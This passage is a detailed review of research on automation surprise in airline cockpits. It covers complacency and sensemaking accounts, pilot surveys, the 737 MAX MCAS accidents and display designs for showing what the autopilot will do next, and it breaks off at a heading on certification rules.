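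Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short flights alone in a moving simulator of a light aircraft with two propellers. Six flights included an unexpected event: an engine failure, a flap stuck on one side, heavy cargo sliding towards the tail, a lightning strike, the main display going black, or a false stall warning. The other two were a normal takeoff and a normal landing.

While flying, the pilots also heard numbers over their headsets and had to click a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. The researchers measured how much more slowly the pilots answered in the 28 seconds after each event than in a test on the runway. After each flight, the pilots rated statements such as "It made me physically flinch" for startle and "I did not see it coming" for surprise. These ratings gave each pilot a startle score and a surprise score, both from 1 to 5.

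Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each additional point of startle, after adjusting for differences between pilots and between flights. Across the whole scale, this would amount to a delay of about a fifth of a second. Surprise had no statistically significant effect on speed, and neither startle nor surprise had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

The demands of flying mattered at least as much as startle and surprise. After the engine failure, pilots answered 257 milliseconds more slowly than in the normal takeoff, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise. The stuck flap and the shifting cargo, which also required the pilots to correct the aircraft by hand, slowed them by about 130 milliseconds each. When the main display went black, the pilots were surprised but not very startled, and the effect soon wore off. They did not have to intervene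 and could keep flying with the backup display and the view outside.

Across the eight flights, pilots tended to answer more slowly on the more surprising ones. But those flights also tended to be more startling, and eight are too few to separate the effect of surprise from that of their other differences. The researchers leave open the possibility that surprise is harmful. They suggest that their events may not have been complicated enough to require much rethinking, and that the effects of surprise may be indirect or delayed.

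None of the events was an automation surprise in which the autopilot was working as designed but doing something the pilot had not expected. A pilot can recognise a black screen at once, even without knowing what caused it, but the crew who flew past their descent point had to search for an old entry in the computer. A test that ends after 28 seconds could miss most of such a search.

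## Are complacency or faulty automation better explanations?

Seven of the 20 pilots in the 747 simulator apparently never looked at the label that showed their aircraft would miss its descent. Perhaps they trusted the automation too much to check it. Other surprises might have happened because the equipment was broken or was using false data. If complacency or faulty equipment explains most surprises, clearer displays and better knowledge of the rules would matter less than the evidence so far suggests.

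### Why a reliable system gets less attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on two habits that researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means accepting a decision aid's suggestions instead of looking for evidence oneself. They explain both in terms of the operator's attention.

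In their account, the operator has come to trust a system because it has worked well for a long time, and other tasks take attention away from monitoring it. Nothing bad happens when the operator monitors less, which strengthens the habit. Some psychologists call this "learned carelessness". When the system eventually does something wrong, the operator either doesn't look at the relevant display or looks without taking it in.

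An operator can become complacent without being lazy or even aware of the change. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention. A pilot who is talking to air traffic control, checking the weather and managing fuel cannot watch everything, so it makes sense to spend the least time on the instrument that has given the least trouble. But the pilot will then miss the rare occasion when that instrument matters.

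Complacency is a better explanation than weak feedback for the last minute before the China Airlines 747 rolled over, because the captain had a working bank indicator in front of him.

To call an operator complacent, one has to know how much monitoring would have been enough. Parasuraman and Manzey assume there is a standard of "optimal attention allocation" for judging a person's performance. Without one, an investigator can only infer complacency from the fact that the operator missed something, so complacency can't explain why the operator missed it. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, similarly object that "complacency" and related terms only blame the operator. Their objection applies better to accident reports than to experiments that measure how often people look at a display.

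Even in experiments, there is only weak support for the complacency account's claim that trust causes people to monitor less. If it does, those who say they trust a system most should check it least, but De Boer and Dekker point out that researchers have not established a strong link between reported trust and monitoring. People may not be able to report their own trust accurately, or something other than trust may determine where they look.

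Many of the experiments also differ from a cockpit in that the equipment fails at random, in a fixed share of the trials. Participants can learn only how often it fails, so a participant who stops checking it has misjudged that frequency. Pilots can learn that vertical navigation is more likely to cause trouble after a change of cruise altitude, and a pilot who fails to check the mode after such a change may not know this.

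The account also does not easily explain the nine pilots in the 747 simulator who looked at the label and did nothing. De Boer and Dekker say it can accommodate them, since looking without seeing might be another effect of biased attention. But then over-trust would explain both pilots who look and pilots who don't, and it is hard to say what observation would count against the account.

Weak feedback also contributes to complacency, which makes the two explanations less opposed than they first appear. Learned carelessness grows for as long as the operator gets no sign that anything is wrong, so a display that lets mode changes go unnoticed encourages it. Telling pilots to be more vigilant would not remove this cause.

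### Holding on to a frame

Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, interviewed 20 airline pilots, who averaged almost 11,000 flight hours, and collected 48 cases in which something had surprised them. They analysed the cases using a theory of sensemaking, the process by which people work out what is going on. In this theory, a person always has a frame, an understanding of the situation that links the available facts and creates expectations about what comes next. The frame also guides where the person looks. A surprise occurs when the person notices something that does not fit the frame.

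The person can then keep the frame and dismiss the new fact, stretch the frame to include it, compare several possible explanations, or switch to a new frame. In one of the cases, a captain was out of the cockpit when a fuel imbalance warning appeared. The first officer found 600 kilograms less fuel in one wing tank than in the other and decided there was a leak. When the captain returned, he was soon convinced too. They worked through the leak checklist, which included items for ruling out other causes, but still shut down a healthy engine.

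The gauge readings contradicted this explanation. The fuller tank still held as much fuel as before takeoff, so neither engine had been using it. The actual fault was a damaged valve that should have let fuel flow between the two sides. Over-trust in automation hardly explains this mistake, since the crew believed their aircraft was leaking. They stopped looking for other causes because they already had one that seemed to fit.

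Another crew forgot to switch on the second autopilot during an approach. Their 737 can fly an automatic go-around only if both autopilots are engaged. When the crew abandoned the landing, the single autopilot disconnected, but the nose still rose because the autopilot had earlier set the trim to push it up. An automatic go-around would also have started with the nose rising. The most obvious cue therefore fitted the crew's wrong frame, and they went on believing that the autopilot was flying. The feedback was weak in the same way as in the missed descent at 29,000 feet.

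Rankin and colleagues describe how people search for an explanation after an automation surprise, which the three-factor account largely leaves out. During descent, one crew heard a warning that their airspeed sensors disagreed, but all their airspeed indicators showed the same speed. They first assumed that the warning was faulty. Then a wind shear system reported a failure, the autothrottle added power, and the aircraft began to climb. The captain described three or four minutes of confusion, during which no checklist applied. He then turned the automation off and flew by hand without knowing what had gone wrong.

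Rankin and colleagues call this abandoning the search for a frame. It is in line with the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's main recommendation. But some of the pilots interviewed warned against taking over too quickly, because flying by hand adds work and can make a confusing situation worse.

The interviews are good evidence of how pilots experience surprises, but not of how often each kind occurs. The pilots described events from memory, and the researchers treat the cases as approximate accounts and draw no statistics from them. The theory also needs sharper predictions before anyone can test it, because it allows for a person keeping a frame, changing it or giving up on it. One such prediction would be that pilots take longer to notice a problem when the first signs fit what they already expect.

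### How often surprises happen

Older surveys asked pilots whether automation still surprised them, but not how often. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, asked 200 Dutch airline pilots how often it did and estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. The pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* mentions a survey of 145 airline pilots by Joris Field, one of the researchers who conducted the sensemaking interviews. That survey found two cases of mode confusion per pilot per year. Mode confusion is a narrower category than automation surprise, so the two figures seem compatible.

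In 90% of the surprises that the Dutch pilots described, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, such as being at the wrong altitude. Only one surprise led to damage. De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to require a report only once every one to three years.

Like the earlier surveys, this one counts only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered. The researchers also recruited volunteers through the pilots' union, websites and briefing rooms, and pilots with a memorable surprise to report may have been more willing to take part, which would make the estimate too high.

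De Boer and Hurts also found that surprises were more common among pilots who had less flying experience, used more complex modes, or had been on duty for more than eight hours. They conclude that surprises result from complex systems and interfaces rather than cognitive errors.

The finding about experience fits poorly with a simple version of the complacency account. If trouble-free flying leads to over-trust, the most experienced pilots should be surprised most often. But experience also teaches pilots some of the rules, which could outweigh any growth in complacency. The finding about complex modes would be expected if surprises come from poor prediction. However, long duty periods probably matter because tired people pay less attention, so a purely technical explanation would be incomplete.

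### A test of the two accounts

De Boer and Dekker used the same survey to compare the complacency and sensemaking accounts directly. They derived three contrasting predictions and found that the answers favoured sensemaking each time:

| Question about the pilot's latest surprise | Prediction from complacency | Prediction from sensemaking | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it reduce your trust in the system? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change; 9% a reduction of 4 or more on a scale from 1 to 6 |
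| How was it discovered? | An alert or the other pilot | The pilot, when the mismatch became large enough | 89% the pilot; 7% an alert; 5% the other pilot |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, or poor situation awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% named a system malfunction as one cause |

The first comparison is weaker than it looks. Parasuraman and Manzey say that a single contrary experience may reduce trust considerably, and 41% of the pilots did report at least a slight reduction. The passage from Parasuraman and Manzey that de Boer and Dekker quote in their preprint is about the *first* failure after a long period of good performance. The pilots in the survey had a median of 7,500 flight hours. At three surprises a year, most of them would have had many before the one they described, so their trust may have settled long ago. A pilot who had pressed the wrong button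 would also have little reason to trust the autopilot less.

The second comparison mainly reflects how the researchers worded the question. They asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours surprises that pilots noticed for themselves. The two pilots in a cockpit also see most of the same events. If one usually spotted the problem and told the other, and both remembered it equally well, about half of the answers would credit a colleague. Only 5% did, so either both pilots usually notice at the same time or they mostly remember the surprises they discovered themselves. De Boer and Dekker consider whether pilots remember their own successes better, but call the idea slightly far-fetched.

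Complacent pilots would also discover most of their surprises themselves if they noticed them when the aircraft flew past its descent point. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to know what the pilot noticed and how long the evidence had been displayed.

De Boer and Dekker report highly significant results for the first two comparisons, but these show only that the pilots' answers were not spread evenly over the available options. The results would have been just as significant if nearly all the pilots had lost all trust in the automation.

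The third comparison has two problems, one of which is arithmetical. The pilots could name several causes, and they gave 315 for the 180 surprises. De Boer and Dekker say that too much trust was a cause in "38 cases (12%)". But 38 is 12% of the 315 causes and 21% of the 180 surprises, while their other main percentages appear to be shares of the surprises. For example, if their 24% for wrong manual input and 19% for lack of knowledge were shares of the 315 causes, only about three mentions would be left for all the remaining options on the list. The error is in the published article as well as the preprint. With the same denominator throughout, the causes are as follows:

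| Cause | Approximate mentions | Share of the 180 surprises |
|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 113 | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | 43 | 24% |
| Too much trust or complacency | 38 | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge about aircraft systems | 34 | 19% |
| Lack of situation awareness | 25 | 14% |

Pilots named over-trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. But when asked about surprises in general, they rated lack of knowledge as a slightly more frequent cause than over-trust (3.1 against 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 6).

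The case for sensemaking now depends almost entirely on how one interprets "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker point out that the phrase could mean that the equipment was broken, that it followed its programming but did not do what the designer intended, or that it worked as intended while the pilot expected something else. They think the third is the most common, because aircraft systems must meet strict certification requirements, and they count the 63% as evidence that pilots did not understand the automation.

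This could be right, because pilots who misunderstand a system often do not know it, as Sarter and Woods found in their simulator, and so would be likely to blame the equipment. At least 39 of the 180 pilots must have reported both a malfunction and no loss of trust, which suggests that many did not mean anything very serious by "malfunction". Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) note in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that operators care mainly about what automation does for them and tend to see any loss of that support as a failure.

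But the interpretation assumes what the survey was supposed to test. The questionnaire had a separate option for lack of knowledge, and most pilots did not choose it. Actual faults also surprise pilots. Rankin and colleagues describe one case that involved a damaged fuel valve and another that probably involved a faulty sensor that kept the autopilot from staying engaged. *Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015), an analysis of pilots' incident reports, includes cases where the automation produced an alert or disconnected. A pilot could reasonably call either a malfunction.

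Pilots can also be surprised by behaviour they fully understand. One Dutch pilot described programming a new approach when the aircraft was already flying one. In lateral navigation mode, the aircraft may then turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot wrote that the reason was clear, but that "a fraction of a second you are still surprised".

The survey gives a useful estimate of how often surprises happen, but it does not settle which account is better. For each reported malfunction, researchers could check the aircraft's maintenance records for a fault and ask the pilot to explain what the automation had done. This would separate broken equipment from mistaken expectations without relying on how anyone interprets the word "malfunction."

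### When the automation is wrong about the world

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, false data led the automation to act against the pilots. Flight control software called MCAS was meant to push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too far. It judged this from the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, as measured by a single sensor. On both flights the sensor wrongly indicated a dangerously high angle, and MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down even though the aircraft's attitude was normal.

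In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of literal-minded machines, which follow their instructions exactly even in situations their makers did not have in mind. MCAS was literal-minded. Its response would have suited an aircraft that was really pitching up, but the software did not check whether this one was. The 737 that stayed level at 29,000 feet also followed its instructions, but its data were correct, and the crew could end the surprise by starting the descent themselves.

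Woods and Sarter had earlier described a troublesome kind of cockpit automation as "strong, silent, difficult to direct". Strong automation has the authority to do much on its own. Silent automation gives weak feedback. Automation is difficult to direct if operators cannot easily stop it or make it do something else. MCAS had all three properties, and it also acted wrongly.

It moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, faster than the pilots could with their electric trim switches. It stopped after about ten seconds, but started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed too high an angle. The pilots could interrupt it, but that didn't end the problem.

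Pilots had unusually little information about MCAS. Before the first crash, they did not know it existed, because Boeing had not described it by name in the manuals or training. Boeing had also designed an alert for when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on about 80% of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this before the first crash, but the US regulator learned of it only afterwards.

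*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* calls the accidents a catastrophic failure of transparency. This seems right for the first crew, who had both a knowledge gap and a display gap, in Degani and colleagues' terms. A working alert would have shown them that two sensors disagreed, but not that a system they had never heard of was using one of those sensors to move the tail.

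Better feedback could have helped the pilots detect the error. If a message had shown, when MCAS first acted, that it was trimming the nose down because of a high angle of attack, the pilots could have checked that reason against the horizon, their airspeed and the second sensor, and found that it was false. A message that gave only the action would have been less useful, since a nose-down command is sometimes correct. When automation may be acting on a wrong measurement, its operators need to see that measurement as well as the automation's mode and next action.

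Complacency explains little here. Both crews were struggling with an aircraft that kept pitching down, not ignoring a quiet system they had come to trust. The first crew had no opinion of MCAS, so they could not have trusted it too much. Trust in the rest of the automation did not make either crew miss anything the cockpit plainly showed.

### Knowing what is wrong and being unable to stop it

The second accident shows the limits of feedback more clearly. By then, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and recommended that pilots stop it by switching off the electric trim and turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand to move the stabiliser back. The Ethiopian crew switched off the trim, but they were flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail prevented them from turning the wheel enough. The only other way to move the stabiliser was to switch the electric trim back on, and when they did,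 MCAS activated again.

This crew had information that the first crew lacked, and the aircraft still crashed. The flights also differed in other ways, so the two accidents are not a controlled comparison. But the second accident alone shows that an operator can know which system is misbehaving, have a procedure for it, and still lack the means to recover.

The timing of feedback would still have mattered. The wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and the stabiliser moves further from where it should be. A clear message at the first activation might have led the crew to switch off the trim while they could still turn the wheel. Such a message becomes less useful the longer the automation keeps acting, and with strong automation it can become almost useless within a few activations.

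Designers can therefore get more from good feedback by limiting what the automation can do before someone has time to respond. The designers of MCAS could have let it act only once, or only when two sensors agreed. They could also have given pilots a simple way to disable it while keeping the electric trim. Each of these changes would have given the pilots a better chance of surviving, even without improving their understanding.

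Milder versions of the same problem occur in everyday automation. The crew who had to turn off the whole automatic flight system to get out of approach mode could see what the aircraft was doing and knew they did not want it, so their problem had become how to control it. One could add "How do I stop it?" to Wiener's questions about what the automation is doing and why.

Woods and Sarter's three factors help explain why a surprise occurs and how long it lasts, but the harm it does depends largely on the automation's authority and on whether the operator can redirect it in time. Nearly all the surprises in the Dutch survey ended harmlessly, presumably because pilots could still correct the aircraft once they noticed.

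### What counts as an automation failure?

To the pilots in the MAX accidents, the sensor, the software, the missing alert and the awkward procedure were all parts of the same aircraft. People could say afterwards that the automation had not failed, because the software did what its engineers had specified. But they were treating the sensor as something outside the system.

In 2024, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a debate about such definitions. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) had argued that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about how people will respond. A narrow definition covers cases where a function suddenly stops working or gives a wrong output. They proposed adding systemic failures, in which components interact badly or operate outside the conditions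 they were designed for, and breakdowns between people and automation, such as hidden modes. They listed mistakes by operators and organisations separately.

Most of the surprises that researchers have studied in pilots would not be failures under the narrow definition. In the 737 at 29,000 feet, for example, nothing had stopped working. An experiment in which the autopilot suddenly fails tests whether people notice the failure, but it gives little evidence about whether they would notice that a working autopilot had an old altitude in its computer. Results on complacency that come mainly from sudden failures may therefore not apply to the typical automation surprise.

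In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, one of fifteen commentaries that accompanied the article, Chiou (2024) doubted that anyone could sort failures into separate categories. For example, an operator may not understand the automation because of inadequate training, but also because a confusing interface kept them from learning on the job. Chiou would allow several labels for one event, so that the people responsible for each part have to solve the problem together.

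Chiou also warned that labels influence whom investigators blame. "Automation failure" draws attention to the technology, and "human performance" to the operator and their training. Neither label naturally draws attention to the company that left MCAS out of the manual, or to the regulator that approved the aircraft. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, likewise wanted to view failures as part of a system of many people and machines.

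Mumaw (2024) argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it performs as designed. This focus is practical because a pilot in the middle of a surprise often cannot tell whether the automation has failed or is following an unfamiliar rule. The crew with the conflicting airspeed warning never found out which it was, but a display showing what the autothrottle was responding to would have helped them in either case.

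But an interface includes controls as well as displays. If designers take Mumaw's advice to mean only that the cockpit should display more information, they could build an aircraft whose pilots can see why it is pitching down but cannot stop it.

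## How can a cockpit display show what the automation will do next?

The flight mode annunciator shows which modes are active and armed, and pilots have to work out the rest. Woods and Sarter wanted fundamentally new displays that meet three requirements:

1. They show transitions, so that a change is as easy to see as the state it leads to.
2. They show the future: what should happen next, and when.
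3. They form patterns, so that a pilot can spot something abnormal at a glance instead of reading separate items and combining them.

Changes on the annunciator are easy to miss. Its only sign of what the automation will do next is an armed mode, and it doesn't show when that mode will take over. To form an overall picture, the pilot has to combine several labels with numbers from elsewhere on the display.

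### The moving map and the view from the side

Woods and Sarter recommend the moving map as a model. It shows the aircraft as a symbol on a line that represents the route. Before a turn, the pilot sees the bend ahead and how far away it is. During the turn, the symbol follows the bend, and afterwards the next leg lies straight ahead. If the autopilot is not following the route, the symbol drifts off the line, and the pilot can see this without knowing which mode is responsible.

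Climbs and descents were harder to picture. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Knowing Where You Are Vertically* (2000), cockpits displayed hundreds of pieces of data but not the aircraft's position relative to its intended vertical path, which pilots had to imagine. The MD-11, a three-engined airliner, was a partial exception. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) surveyed 203 MD-11 pilots and found that 89% always or usually used symbols on the navigation display to monitor where they were on the vertical path. But knowing the aircraft's present position on the path is less useful than seeing the path ahead.

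A turn stays in the same place on the map however fast the aircraft flies, but a descent path depends on speed, weight, wind and thrust, and the aircraft may be unable to follow it without going too fast. Woods and Sarter call vertical navigation a four-dimensional problem, presumably because time matters as well as position. They thought pilots would need some form of vertical profile display.

Such a display, now usually called a vertical situation display and fitted to the Boeing 787, draws the flight from the side, with distance ahead along the bottom and altitude up the edge. How much a pilot can learn from it about the automation depends on whether it draws the stored plan or a prediction based on the engaged modes and current settings. The 737 crew at 29,000 feet had a descent stored in their computer. A line showing that plan would have started down at the descent point, as the crew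 wrongly expected the aircraft to do. A predicted line would have run level past that point, and the crew could have seen this several minutes beforehand. Drawing both lines would let a crew see at a glance that the plan and the prediction differ.

Feary and colleagues mention an earlier study by Crowther and colleagues (1994), in which a computer-based lesson showed pilots the vertical path together with the current mode and predictions of future modes. The results suggested that this improved their awareness of vertical modes, though the display was not a cockpit instrument. The autopilot tutor that Sherry and colleagues built also includes a small intent display, which has no equivalent in the real cockpit. An overlay on the main flight display marks the region where the autopilot will begin to capture the selected altitude. A pilot about to dial in a new altitude could see from it whether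 the capture was about to start.

### One descent on two annunciators

Feary and colleagues kept the annunciator but changed its words. In earlier airliners, pilots chose the target speed and altitude and the mode, a task engineers call guidance. The annunciator only had to show how the autopilot was carrying out those decisions, for example by using pitch to control speed. In the MD-11, the flight management system also took over guidance, using 289 rules to choose targets and modes, but the labels still described only the method of control.

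Suppose air traffic control keeps an MD-11 at its cruising altitude past the descent point and then clears it to descend to 14,000 feet. The aircraft is now above its planned path, so the flight management system idles the engines and uses pitch to hold 355 knots, about 10 knots below the maximum, to get back to the path quickly.

On another flight, the aircraft starts down on time, but the computer has calculated a path too steep to follow without gaining too much speed. The system again idles the engines and controls speed with pitch. This time it holds 340 knots until the path becomes shallower, as it does later in the descent.

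| Situation | Standard annunciator | New annunciator |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft started down late and is returning to its path | 355 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 355, LATE DESCENT 14000 |
| The path is too steep and the system is limiting the speed | 340 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 340, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

The standard annunciator accurately shows PITCH and IDLE in both descents. Only the speed differs, so a pilot has to know how the computer chooses its speed to tell them apart. On the new annunciator, LATE DESCENT explains the high speed and implies that the aircraft might miss the next altitude restriction because it is still too high.

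Before the descent, the new annunciator reads CRUISE. It changes to LATE DESCENT when the aircraft starts down, and presumably to the label for an ordinary descent once the aircraft is back on its path. A pilot who knows this sequence can name the next step, but neither annunciator shows when it will happen. A side view with a predicted path would show this. If the predicted path passed above a restriction, the pilot could extend the airbrakes in time to meet it.

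### Did the new labels improve prediction?

In the MD-11 survey, 47% of pilots had at least occasionally encountered speed targets they could not predict. The finding that 20% of pilots used vertical navigation in descent comes from the same survey and counts only those who always used it. Another 71% usually did, so pilots had considerably more practice with it than the 20% figure suggests.

In the experiment, 27 MD-11 pilots flew a simulator from Portland to Seattle. One group had the standard annunciator and no extra training. The second had the same annunciator but spent about two hours the night before on a computer course on vertical navigation. The third took the course and flew with the new labels. Feary and colleagues stopped the simulator at eight points and asked the pilots what the aircraft was doing, where its speed and altitude targets came from, and how this would change at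 the next event. The pilots also used sliding strips printed with labels and numbers to show what they expected the annunciator to display next.

| Correct answers | Standard labels, no course | Standard labels, course | New labels, course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next annunciator reading | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Current situation, all questions | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| What the aircraft is doing now | 60% | 70% | 83% |
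| Next situation, all questions | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Altitude target in the next situation | 64% | 79% | 96% |

The group with the new labels did significantly better than both other groups at building the next reading, and significantly better than the untrained group on the current situation and the next altitude target. The course alone made no significant difference on any measure. Feary and colleagues write that the trained group had higher averages than the untrained group throughout, but its average on the questions about the next situation was slightly lower (77% against 79%).

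Part of the new display's advantage came from the way the test was designed. For the next reading, pilots with the new labels had to choose one behaviour name, while the others had to choose two control modes. The answer sheets also used the same behaviour names as the new display, so pilots who had it could copy some answers, while the others had to translate. Feary and colleagues acknowledge this. The result for altitude targets is more convincing, because the source of a target is not simply the name on the display.

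Pilots with the new labels also had less experience, averaging 604 hours on the MD-11 compared with 1,672 in the untrained group. If experience helps, the new labels may be better than the scores suggest. But no group used the labels without taking the course, so the experiment cannot show how they would work for an untrained pilot.

The pilots had their displays in view and as much time as they needed. Sarter and Woods's objection to Endsley's test applies here too, since pilots who can predict the next mode when asked may not try to in ordinary flight. The researchers also asked them to stay in full vertical navigation for as long as possible, although pilots have more trouble when they combine full vertical navigation with simpler modes.

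Most pilots who used the new labels wanted them in their aircraft. Some were uncomfortable about losing the words PITCH and THRUST, which show how the automation is controlling speed. The researchers thought these words would be easy to put back.

### Making changes easier to notice

Better labels help only if pilots look at them. Li, White and colleagues (2016), in *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes on flight mode*, tested an annunciator moved up to the glareshield, near the panel where pilots select modes. The 19 participants, who included aerospace engineers as well as pilots, used it in a 747 simulator. Average fixations were shorter than with the standard position, and pupils were smaller, which the researchers took as a sign of lower workload. However, a short glance is not good evidence that someone understood the label. It could mean that the label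 was easier to read, but Sarter has suggested that pilots' glances at the ordinary annunciator may be short because they prefer other instruments.

A second design links the modes to the numbers that pilots already watch. On a Boeing 777, a pilot may need several steps to find out whether the automation is controlling the airspeed. The pilot reads the autothrottle label and has to know whether it means speed control, which labels such as HOLD do not. If the label means something else, the pilot then reads the pitch label and checks that the autopilot is engaged. In 2013, a 777 hit the sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco after its crew misunderstood how these modes were interacting.

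In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, Li, Horn and colleagues (2020) put a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it. For example, the border around the airspeed disappears when the autothrottle stops controlling the speed, so the pilot can tell without reading a label.

Twenty participants, with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flight experience, watched a recorded approach to Gatwick with each version of the display. They had to call out every change of 10 knots or 100 feet, as well as every change in the mode labels. These were the main results:

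| Measure | Standard display | Green borders | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode changes called out | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.21 |
| Average fixation | 0.46 seconds | 0.39 seconds | 0.87 |
| Rated mental demand | 58 | 51 | 0.41 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation, and 1.21 is large. The borders had no significant effect on the length of eye movements, physical demand or frustration. The published *p*-value for mode changes is 0.023, but the published test statistic (*t* = 5.6) would give a value far below 0.001 with 20 participants, though the difference is significant either way.

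Li and colleagues had participants monitor a recording instead of flying, and asked them to notice changes in the text, not to explain what the modes meant or predict what came next. So the borders did well on the first of Woods and Sarter's requirements, and they form a simple pattern, but they don't show what the automation will do next. They may also work least well when the automation stops controlling the speed, because the pilot then has to notice that a border has disappeared. Some pilots in the 737 experiment were slow to notice a missing glideslope pointer.

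### NASA's tests after 18 accidents and incidents

NASA tried a symbol that appears when the automation stops controlling the speed. This work followed a Commercial Aviation Safety Team study of 18 events in which crews had lost track of what their aircraft was doing. The team found 12 recurring problems, and its recommendations included improving pilots' awareness of the aircraft's attitude, energy and system state.

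In *Regarding Pilot Usage of Display Technologies for Improving Awareness of Aircraft System*, Daniels, Ferguson and colleagues analysed eye movements from an experiment that NASA completed in 2018. Twenty-six airline pilots flew 180 simulated flights in a cockpit modelled on the 787. One new design showed white X markers on three sides of the airspeed scale when the automation was no longer directly controlling the speed. To test the markers, the researchers disconnected the autothrottle without a warning sound while the crew was busy, and the aircraft slowly lost speed.

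In one run, the flying pilot looked at the markers but did not mention the speed for 49 seconds, during which it dropped from 225 to 200 knots. The pilot spent only 10 of those seconds looking at the main flight display. In another run, the pilot noticed the problem after 102 seconds, when the aircraft had lost 84 knots and was close to a stall. Daniels and colleagues suggest that pilots who looked at the markers without reacting had either had too little training with them or had not taken them in. Nine pilots in the 747 study likewise looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing.

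Daniels and colleagues assume that pilots missed the significance of the markers whenever they were recorded glancing at them, which may be too harsh. They counted glances until a pilot spoke about the speed or added thrust, so the count would include a glance that alerted the pilot to the problem. The eye data for the markers are also not compared with flights without them, so they cannot show whether the markers helped pilots notice the falling speed sooner.

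Another NASA design had a clearer benefit. When equipment failed, it gave the crew a diagram of which data were still valid and which functions they had lost, along with a shorter electronic checklist. After an unreliable airspeed warning, for example, the diagram showed that all the automation was inoperable and that the aircraft was now taking its speed from another source. With this design, the pilot who was not flying finished the checklist about 2 to 4 minutes sooner on average, though some of the saving must have come from the checklist being shorter. Such a diagram could still have helped the crew in Rankin and colleagues' interviews who received conflicting airspeed warnings, because it would have shown them at the start what the automation could no longer do.

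### Sounds and vibrations

In the 102-second run, the pilot realised what was happening when the stick shaker started. This device vibrates the control column as the aircraft approaches a stall, so it can alert a pilot who is looking elsewhere. But it activates only when a threshold is crossed, so the warning comes late.

A designer could use a gentler vibration or a short tone for indirect mode changes. Many of these changes are routine, so it would be better to reserve the cue for unusual ones, such as the 737's change from vertical speed to level change. None of these experiments tried such a cue. Donmez and colleagues (2009), cited by Li and colleagues, found that continuous sounds kept people informed about a task they were monitoring but interfered with their other tasks. A short tone may also end before a busy pilot has time to think about it, and it cannot show what the aircraft will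 do next, so at best it would prompt the pilot to check a display that does.

### Wrong assumptions and crowded displays

A predicted path depends on the wind values the computer uses to calculate it. MD-11 pilots could improve the calculated descent by entering forecast winds and temperatures, but 24% of those surveyed seldom or never did so, and another 20% did so only occasionally. One said he had tried it for a while and could not tell the difference. Another said the data did not arrive until the busiest part of the flight had begun. If the tailwind is stronger than the value used in the calculation, the path will be too steep, and the aircraft may enter the DESCENT OVERSPEED condition.

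A predicted flight path drawn as a line on a side view looks equally precise whether or not anyone has entered a wind forecast. A designer could show which forecast the prediction uses, or replace the line with a band that widens with distance to show growing uncertainty. The prediction also assumes that air traffic control will not intervene, although controllers often do during a descent. It is most reliable over the next minute or two, when a surprise also does the most harm.

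Each new symbol also takes attention away from the others. Li and colleagues warn that a conspicuous cue can distract pilots from what they are doing and make other information harder to notice. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle", which says that people have to process more information as a situation gets worse, so any extra work a display creates comes when they are already busiest. Automatically hiding less important information can help, but it may also hide something the crew needs.

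### Would simpler modes be better?

Designers could also reduce the number of rules that pilots need to see. The new MD-11 labels grouped the automation's behaviour under a few names, but the 289 rules remained. Woods and Sarter give very high priority to simplifying indirect mode changes and making them fit pilots' mental models. Leveson and Palmer's repair to the MD-88 autopilot was of this kind, since it removed the need for a display to warn that turning a wheel had cancelled the capture.

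Manufacturers could remove some modes, but the industry would have to agree on which. Airlines teach different sets of "basic" modes, and modes that do the same thing have different names in different aircraft. Woods and Sarter explain that cockpits become complex without anyone intending it, because manufacturers add features for different customers and pilots have to manage the result. Airlines already simplify informally by telling crews not to use certain features. Pilots then have less to practise, but they can still select an unused mode by mistake.

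Simplifying the automation has a drawback when a complicated rule does something useful. For example, a manufacturer that removed the 737's automatic switch to level change mode would have to protect the aircraft from a stall in some other way. None of the experiments on new displays compared them with simpler automation, so there is no direct evidence about which would prevent more surprises for the same effort.

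### What certification rules require

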